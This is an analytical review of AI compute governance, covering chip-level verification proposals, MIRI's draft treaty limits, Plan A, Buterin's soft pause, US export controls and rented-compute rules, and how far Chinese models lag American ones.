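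Many plans for international agreements do not depend on such chips either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into the chip. Those four also include checks that use equipment outside the chip, but it is unknown whether outside equipment can cover every case.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such design, which would remove the need for rival states to trust the same processor. A device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would calculate hashes of the traffic and send them to the other state. The owner would keep the traffic and later have to produce whichever parts the other state chose to check, in a facility that kept the contents private. A passive optical splitter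 would let the owner see everything sent to the other state, so each side would rely on its own equipment and the physics of light.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that someone also monitors the building, and rechecking the recorded work exactly is still a research problem. If the plan succeeds, the case for using open AI hardware for verification will be weaker, because rivals could verify each other's data centres without agreeing on a chip design. Cankaya and colleagues still see transparent designs as useful extra protection.

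### Chips that run only published models

In 2026 Andre Kramer proposed hardware checks that would make AI development public. Before running a model, an advanced chip would calculate a checksum, similar to a hash, of the model's weights. The chip would refuse to run or train the model unless the developer had published the weights or the latest changes to them. Several parties, perhaps three, would also have to verify a training run before it could continue. Kramer distrusts both company promises and central licensing because each creates a single point of failure, and he hopes openness would make an indefinite global pause unnecessary.

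By Ansari's ratings, this is a long way off. To block a model from running, the chip would need the kind of built-in enforcement that still requires R&D, and joint approval of training is speculative. The scheme would also need a trusted public record of every model's weights. Kramer himself calls it a huge undertaking.

Misuse is a more serious objection, because it would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly. A developer could not run a new model to test it until the weights were public. If the tests then showed that the model could help someone design a pathogen, it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The rule could exempt safety testing, but then someone would have to decide who qualified, and Kramer wanted to avoid a central licensing body.

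Publishing a model's weights also prevents its developer from monitoring all use for signs of misuse. One critic of the proposal pointed to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected from patterns of use over many sessions, although the separate requests had seemed harmless. If the attackers had run an open-weights model on their own machines, no company would have seen the pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, open weights are the only way for an AI to truly be its user's property, but they also make gatekeeping impossible and let criminals use the model.

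Kramer replies that public access need not mean equal access, and that other safeguards could accompany the scheme. These measures would reduce the danger, but a model that only approved people can download no longer has open weights in the usual sense. The rule could also harm people with good reasons for secrecy. A hospital that adapted a model to its patients' records would have to publish the changes, which might reveal something about the records.

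*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes instead that chips block any model that fails a safety requirement, whether or not its weights are public. This addresses misuse more directly, but the people who set the requirement would have great power over which models anyone could run. Kramer's condition is easier to apply impartially because comparing two checksums doesn't require judging whether a model is dangerous.

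Kramer suggests starting much smaller, with hardware that only confirms that a model is the one its developer published. Customers who rent an open-weights model from a cloud company could then check that the company had not altered it or substituted a cheaper one. This would not force anyone to publish anything, and it could build on the signed reports AI chips already produce.

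## How would control of data centres work?

Governments could start to control data centres before they have chips that report on their own use. The most detailed plans start with registers, sales records and inspectors, and add technical checks later. The plans differ in how much AI development they would allow. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, would stop frontier training for years and perhaps decades. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let the United States and China continue at an agreed pace. Buterin's "soft pause" would change little until an emergency, and then shut down most of the world's AI chips for a year or two.

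### A ceiling on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, contains the full text of a proposed treaty. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which other states could join later. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The United States and China could each veto its decisions.

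| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code, data and size in advance and uses only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much. People could keep using such models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

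The draft is inconsistent about medium-sized training runs. Its main text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before a run starts, but an explanatory note mentions reporting without approval. If approval is required, either country could block any such run in the coalition.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners would register every group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this threshold, so the rule would cover some universities and medium-sized companies. Each state would have 120 days to submit a list of its chips, with their locations and any available serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would still own their chips, but those with small groups might have to move them to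 a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

Scher and colleagues chose the two limits to fit together. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that rate, the owner of an unregistered group could enter the middle band unnoticed by reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban.

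### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead, with a ceiling below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with 2025 methods. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that year, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

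This margin would soon disappear if research continued. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the compute limit after one year, and Grok 4 in less than six years. The treaty would therefore restrict research on decentralised training, alternatives to machine learning, and better training methods for general-purpose models. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

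The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, which would conflict with open-source hardware. If the technical body banned a line of chip research, nobody in a member state could publish it. An engineer who released the design of a better accelerator could be breaking the law, even if they only wanted to give buyers an alternative to Nvidia.

States would monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor a large share of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small team working on a method that needs little compute would be much harder to find.

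The limit is also low because states would have to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could speed up AI research, governments would have to police inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly pose this problem. Models have become much better at AI research since then, so a treaty signed now might need to cover inference from the start.

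States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. But this ceiling would require a very large sacrifice, since developers could not train successors to today's leading models, perhaps for decades. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a pause of a few years would be enough to make AI safe, has much less reason to agree.

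### How inspectors would find the chips

Scher and colleagues rated ways of finding chips for groups of different sizes. These are the ones they consider very useful to a government searching its own territory:

| H100-equivalents in the group | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
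| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, undercover operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reports, payments to owners, undercover operations, black-market monitoring |

The last row conflicts with the treaty, which gives states 120 days to register every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. On this schedule, many states would miss the deadline without meaning to cheat, and other members could not easily tell them from states that were hiding chips. The paper mentions separate deadlines for groups of different sizes, which would avoid this problem but give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller groups.

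Most of the methods are ordinary police and regulatory work. Chipmakers and server companies such as Nvidia and Dell would hand over several years of sales records, which officials would compare with owners' declarations. Officials could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems. Governments could pay owners to hand in their chips, including broken ones that someone might repair.

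A foreign government has fewer options, because it cannot run undercover operations or compel companies to report. It can look for large sites on satellite images and ask to visit any building with unusually high electricity use. The paper suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter, in case its owner has turned it into a secret data centre. According to the paper, intelligence agencies should be able to find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

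*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors at declared sites could immediately count chips and set up cameras to confirm that none left the building, provided the host country let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues report that it uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals can show that a chip has stayed where it was, but inspectors need other methods to find out what it is computing.

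### What would happen after a breach

Under the draft treaty, a state that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation and should receive one within five days. If still unsatisfied, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

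This procedure has a serious weakness. The Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and these two have the most chips to hide. Scher and colleagues expect both to keep spying on each other, so if one refused an inspection, it would look suspicious and the other could still gather evidence.

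If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The treaty would also let any treaty member act alone, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. That member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The Council would review the attack and could penalise the attacker, but the consensus rule would again protect the Council's own members. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and either surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

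Other states might have little time to respond to an open breach. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2, the largest site, has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If its owner expelled the inspectors and used the whole site for one training run, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days, at the chip speed assumed in the earlier example. The five days allowed for an explanation and the one day for access would take up half of that time. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other states far more warning, perhaps a decade. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing AI services.

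### Plan A's hardware rules

Plan A is a story, told year by year to 2040, of what its creators hope governments will do. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, presents the plan on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he lists its rules for hardware:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
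- Buyers do the same and need further permission to resell chips.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and have to be very secure against cyberattacks.
- Sites that train models enter basic facts, such as the size of each run, in a public database. Someone must also be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- Software on the chips eventually lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Cruder off-switches serve until it is ready.

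Unlike MIRI's treaty, the plan would let developers train new models. The two countries would raise a shared ceiling and then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached about the level of top human experts. Alexander describes the ceiling as a limit on capabilities in one place and on compute in another. The choice affects enforcement, because an inspector can check the planned compute before a run begins but can test a model's capabilities only after some training.

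According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would be 240,000, more than the 145,000 in the earlier training example. The plan therefore also depends on a hidden project progressing too slowly to catch up.

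The checks would cost little compared with the data centres themselves. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives estimates of less than $10 billion for the first equipment and perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. For a campus like New Carlisle, which cost about $35 billion, the addition would be $35 million to $350 million.

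Alexander wrote his list in reply to critics who called the plan a surveillance state. He compares the rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for factories and buyers, which are few and large, but it does not cover the halt, because the medicine rules give foreign governments no power to shut down a factory. He also guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year.

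Alexander describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning that neither side could gain by cheating, however hard it tried. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He is right, but that does not make the plan unworkable. Each country could depend less on the other by using its own equipment and intelligence. The MIRI treaty is also based on this assumption.

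### A pause for emergencies

Buterin's *d/acc* describes the soft pause, in which governments would set up a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. They would use it to gain time to prepare if AI seemed about to become catastrophically dangerous. If the world's stock of AI compute triples each year, as it did in 2025, a 90% cut would set it back about two years and a 99% cut about four.

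In the most technical version, each industrial AI chip would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. A signature would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is one reason Buterin aims for less than 100%. Another is that he wants to avoid harsh measures against small countries.

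A chip that needs regular permission to run is easier to control than one that runs until it receives a stop signal, because an owner could hide a chip or shield it to keep the stop signal from reaching it. Petrie (2025) describes a permission-based design with thousands of small circuits spread through the chip. Each would block essential functions unless it had recently received authorisation, so an owner could not restore the chip by disabling a single part.

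The soft pause would take years to prepare because chips already in use have no such switch. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip had one, nobody retired any old chips, and the total stock kept tripling each year. The old chips would make up a third of the world's compute after one year and a ninth after two. Governments could therefore make a 90% cut after slightly more than two years and a 99% cut after slightly more than four. Engineers would first have to finish the switch and build it into every leading chip. Until then, a pause would depend on legal orders to data-centre owners, and governments could exempt their own armed forces.

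A ban on new data centres would need no special chips. It would slow the growth of compute but leave existing sites running, so it would do little against a dangerous model that was already trained.

The plans differ in who can halt AI. In Buterin's version, any of the three bodies could stop all the chips by withholding its signature. Under Plan A, either of two governments could do so. If each government could choose which sites to halt, one might switch off its rival's chips during a crisis and expect the same in return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with any checking device that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve its use. This would make abuse harder, but it would also let a state that was breaking the agreement veto the halt.

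### Six ways to check compliance

States that agreed on a limit would need to check that declared work was what the owner said it was, and that nobody was doing large undeclared work, either at a known site or in secret. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of doing this, which they call layers. Each layer should be able to provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to get past the rest.

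| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Basic versions exist, but rival states could not yet rely on them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs new devices, analysis methods and small computer clusters that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts check that the declared jobs account for all the computing at a site | Needs better models of power use and tests for faked jobs |
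| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start now |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties |

Sensors could reveal hidden work at a declared site. The owner has to report every job, and inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers they trust. They then estimate the site's total computing from its electricity use, which the sensors measure. If the declared jobs account for less than that total, the owner has left something out.

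This accounting would have to be extremely accurate to enforce MIRI's ceiling. A site with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.3% of that, so a small error in the power estimate could hide it. A limit near the size of Grok 4's run would be much easier to check, because a violation would take up the whole site for months. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to police the use of thousands of chips over several months, so the layers would not be enough for groups of 16 chips.

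Random checks could find smaller violations than power meters can. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that engineers could in principle add to existing data centres using parts already on sale. Like the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for cables leaving a site, it would rely on network taps and commit the owner to a fixed record of what the chips did. Inspectors would then check randomly chosen parts of the record on computers with no outside connection. If a banned run made up 0.3% of the record, they would need to check about 1,000 equal-sized pieces for a 95% chance of including some of it, and they would also have to recognise that part of the record as false.

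The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, but it is hard to know how well they would work. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 92% with 500 people involved but only 22% with 50. These layers are therefore more useful against a large training project than against a few researchers with a new idea. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, which is why the MIRI treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives.

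The signed reports that AI chips already produce also provide some evidence. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research advances substantially.

Forecasts of when the technology will be ready vary partly because they refer to different devices. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for functions inside chips that could withstand a capable state, and say that fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. The shorter forecast is more plausible for equipment outside the chip, which does not need a new chip design. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that developers of such equipment have mostly agreed on a basic version. But Friedman notes that the AI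 Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

If an agreement began before the equipment was ready, inspectors would have to use cruder methods. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. The MIRI treaty would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a site could answer users' questions but not easily train a large model. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors still could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

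## Have controls on chips and data centres changed who can train?

Governments have so far tried only milder controls than these plans propose. A control changes who can train frontier models if it alters the number of developers at the frontier, lengthens the time others need to catch up, or raises the cost of keeping up. By this test, US export controls have probably made training harder for Chinese developers, but several are still less than a year behind the leaders. Public computing projects and bans on building data centres have had less time to show any effect.

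### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, fearing they would help modernise China's military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced tighter restrictions a year later in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Since November 2023, suppliers have also needed a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei now lacks.

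In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers and limits on how many chips some could receive. The rule also controlled exports of advanced models' weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration said it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, though the formal repeal came only in November 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence about what worldwide licensing would do.

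The government next loosened the controls on China itself. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge applications to sell China Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. Previously, they refused such applications by default. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Sellers must check their customers and have the chips tested in the United States, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold for American use.

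Throughout this period, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

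In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that training models for Chinese customers could be a sign of prohibited military use. It did not require a licence for large rentals until 19 November 2026.

### The rule on rented chips

The new rule covers any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power from advanced US-controlled chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's units by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as 16,000 units, and 750 of them reach the threshold.

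At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 750 H100s would take about 53 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but only about four months to train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in early 2025. So the rule prevents Chinese companies from renting enough chips for a frontier run without a licence, but lets them run experiments and train smaller models. A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting one job between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

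Enforcement depends on data-centre owners checking their customers. A chip supplier must find out who those customers are and who controls them. If the owner will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was needed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Owners who were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

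The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS suspects of passing too many chips on to others. American companies can be exempt if they report their shipments. Another exemption covers computing for commercial recommendation systems, which companies such as ByteDance use to choose what their users see.

It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed that bill. The rule may also be weaker in practice than on paper, since BIS will decide each application separately and has not said what it will consider.

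### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models usually match the performance of the best American ones after three to nine months, depending on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag for models with open weights, which include most leading Chinese models. For each model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a combined index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before. The leading closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

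Among government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One of the comparisons in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from nine public and eight private tests.

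| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weights models with closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese with best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
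| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private tests matters most. Developers can prepare a model for tests whose questions are public, and training on a stronger model's answers may help more with familiar questions than with new ones, so a three-month lag on a general index is probably the low end of the range. None of these comparisons includes models that companies have trained but not released.

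Some reports describe the gap between American and Chinese models as closed. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's *AI Index*, which found that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times. But an American model has topped Epoch AI's index continuously since 2023. The two findings measure different things, since a follower can be a few percent behind on a test and still need months to catch up, or lead on one test and trail on most others.

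The measured lag has not consistently grown or shrunk. Epoch AI put the average for open-weights models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. These changes are small compared with the differences between tests, so they don't show whether the controls were becoming more or less effective.

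### Did the controls fail?

The case that the controls failed rests largely on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible part of websites, after US officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Moonshot, which had about 300 employees, was three years old, so it started after the first controls and got near the frontier while they were in force. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, argues that a shortage of chips made Moonshot find ways to train with less compute. If she is right, the controls partly caused the efficiency that let Moonshot keep up.

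The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, replied that the model was in line with the trend of earlier Chinese models. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and more probably six. On this view, Kimi K3 is no evidence that the controls had stopped working, because the lag had not shrunk much. Patel agrees that a talented team made up for much of the missing compute, but he notes that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. If so, Kimi K3 shows that the controls did not stop Moonshot while they left this large gap open, but it is little evidence of how well they would work if the gap were closed.

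A shortage of chips has limited how many people Chinese developers can serve. Liu (2026) reported in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity. Dean W. Ball, now at OpenAI, thinks this shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights. If they cannot run a model for everyone who wants it, they lose less by letting others run it. The controls may therefore have had the unintended effect of giving people outside China more open-weights models.

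There is no period without controls to compare with, because the controls began nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023. But if Chinese developers are seven months behind on average, and would not have been ahead without the controls, the controls have delayed them by at most seven months on average. Most of that lag may have other causes.

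Amazon has one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips and faces no export controls. By Raschka's measure, its open-weights model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. Freedom from export controls is evidently not enough to keep up. But Moonshot might still gain from more chips, and Amazon may not have published its best model.

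### What losing rented chips might do

Moonshot expects to release major models more slowly if the November rule cuts it off from chips abroad, according to a Reuters report based on people familiar with the company (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). It usually releases a major model every six months, but without any overseas compute it would expect to take twelve months or more, because the capacity available in China could not make up the difference. Its next major model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. At about $2 an hour, that money would have paid for 75 million H100-hours, about 22% of the chip time needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in the earlier example.

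A longer interval between models would have a large effect on the lag. Until a developer releases something better, it falls another day behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in this way within a month of its release. Suppose that a developer is always 64 days behind when it releases a model and publishes no smaller updates:

| Time between models | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
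|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 14 months | 8 months |

The lag for China as a whole would grow less than this, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. But if slower training also meant that each model was further behind on release day, the lag would grow more.

The forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a rule that had been in force for little more than a week. Chinese developers are also losing another advantage, because Anthropic and OpenAI have become better at blocking distillation, or training on their models' answers. The same report partly attributes the delay of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, and Moonshot's slower progress to these safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts an overall lag of up to nine months, but attributes much of the increase to the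 blocking of distillation.

Comparing Chinese companies could separate the two causes. They all face the new safeguards against distillation, but they do not all depend on rented American chips. Moonshot trains mostly on rented compute and prefers providers abroad, while DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips. If the controls matter, Moonshot's releases should slow much more than DeepSeek's during 2027. If both slow equally, distillation is the likelier explanation. If neither slows, both the controls and distillation mattered less than people thought.

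This comparison will work only if BIS refuses most licences and renters find no other way around the rule. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It would also help to know how much compute went into each model. If Moonshot released Kimi K4 on time after training it with far less compute, that would support Somaia's view that skill can substitute for chips. If it had secretly kept access to rented chips, an on-time release would only show that the rule was hard to enforce.

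### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

A government can also act through the companies that run data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this could extend US power abroad. States can claim legal authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies' conduct in other countries. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Sweden, both Sweden and the United States may have a claim to regulate it.

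The team used an AI search tool to ask about each of 193 countries, then examined the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. For each project, they recorded who ran the site or provided its cloud service, the investment, the intended use and any delays. Few projects had public details about their chips, so the team used investment as a rough substitute for compute.

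| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run relatively few sites, but these are much larger than average. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is inside the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the total. For AI data centres, replacing the 48% with 56% gives about 80%.

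These percentages are very uncertain. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, and if American companies ran all of that too, the total would rise from 76% to about 93%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the real share under American companies may be lower. The wording of the search question may also have affected the result, because it asked about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies, many of which are American. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before many of today's largest AI sites existed. Even so, the broad finding fits the more recent estimate that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute.

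If data-centre operators checked their customers and disconnected those who broke the rules, governments would not need to wait for new chips. The US government could have rule-breakers cut off even from chips it had allowed to be exported years ago. An ordinary export ban affects only future sales, and it would become less effective if other countries learned to make competitive chips.

A legal claim does not guarantee control, however. If the host country's laws conflicted with the American order, the operator would have to break one or the other. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would need to negotiate with host governments. If it used its power too often, customers could move to operators from other countries. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa already have large projects with no known American or Chinese operator.

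The November rule covers some of those projects because it applies to the chips themselves, wherever they are and whoever runs them. All the AI projects in the study that disclosed their graphics processors used American designs. A Malaysian company with no American owners could therefore still need permission from BIS to rent its Nvidia chips to Moonshot. If the company ignored the rule, the US government could cut off its supply of new chips, but would find it harder to switch off those already installed than if an American company ran the site.

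The study implies that other governments do not always gain control over a data centre by building it at home. A country that pays for an AI site and hires an American operator may give the US government a say in who can train there. Hiring a domestic company would reduce this risk, but the site would probably still depend on American chips.

### Would a ban on building hold back the leaders?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much broader control in March 2026, a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards on AI were in place. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A national ban is unlikely in the near future, because a new version would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump has promoted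 data-centre construction.

If such a ban passed, it would slow frontier AI development, because the leading developers' compute has been growing much faster than existing buildings could support. Google, Meta and SpaceX would be less affected than some other leaders, because they could keep using the sites they own and replace old chips with faster ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their data centres, so they would have to compete for a fixed number of buildings, some of which belong to their rivals.

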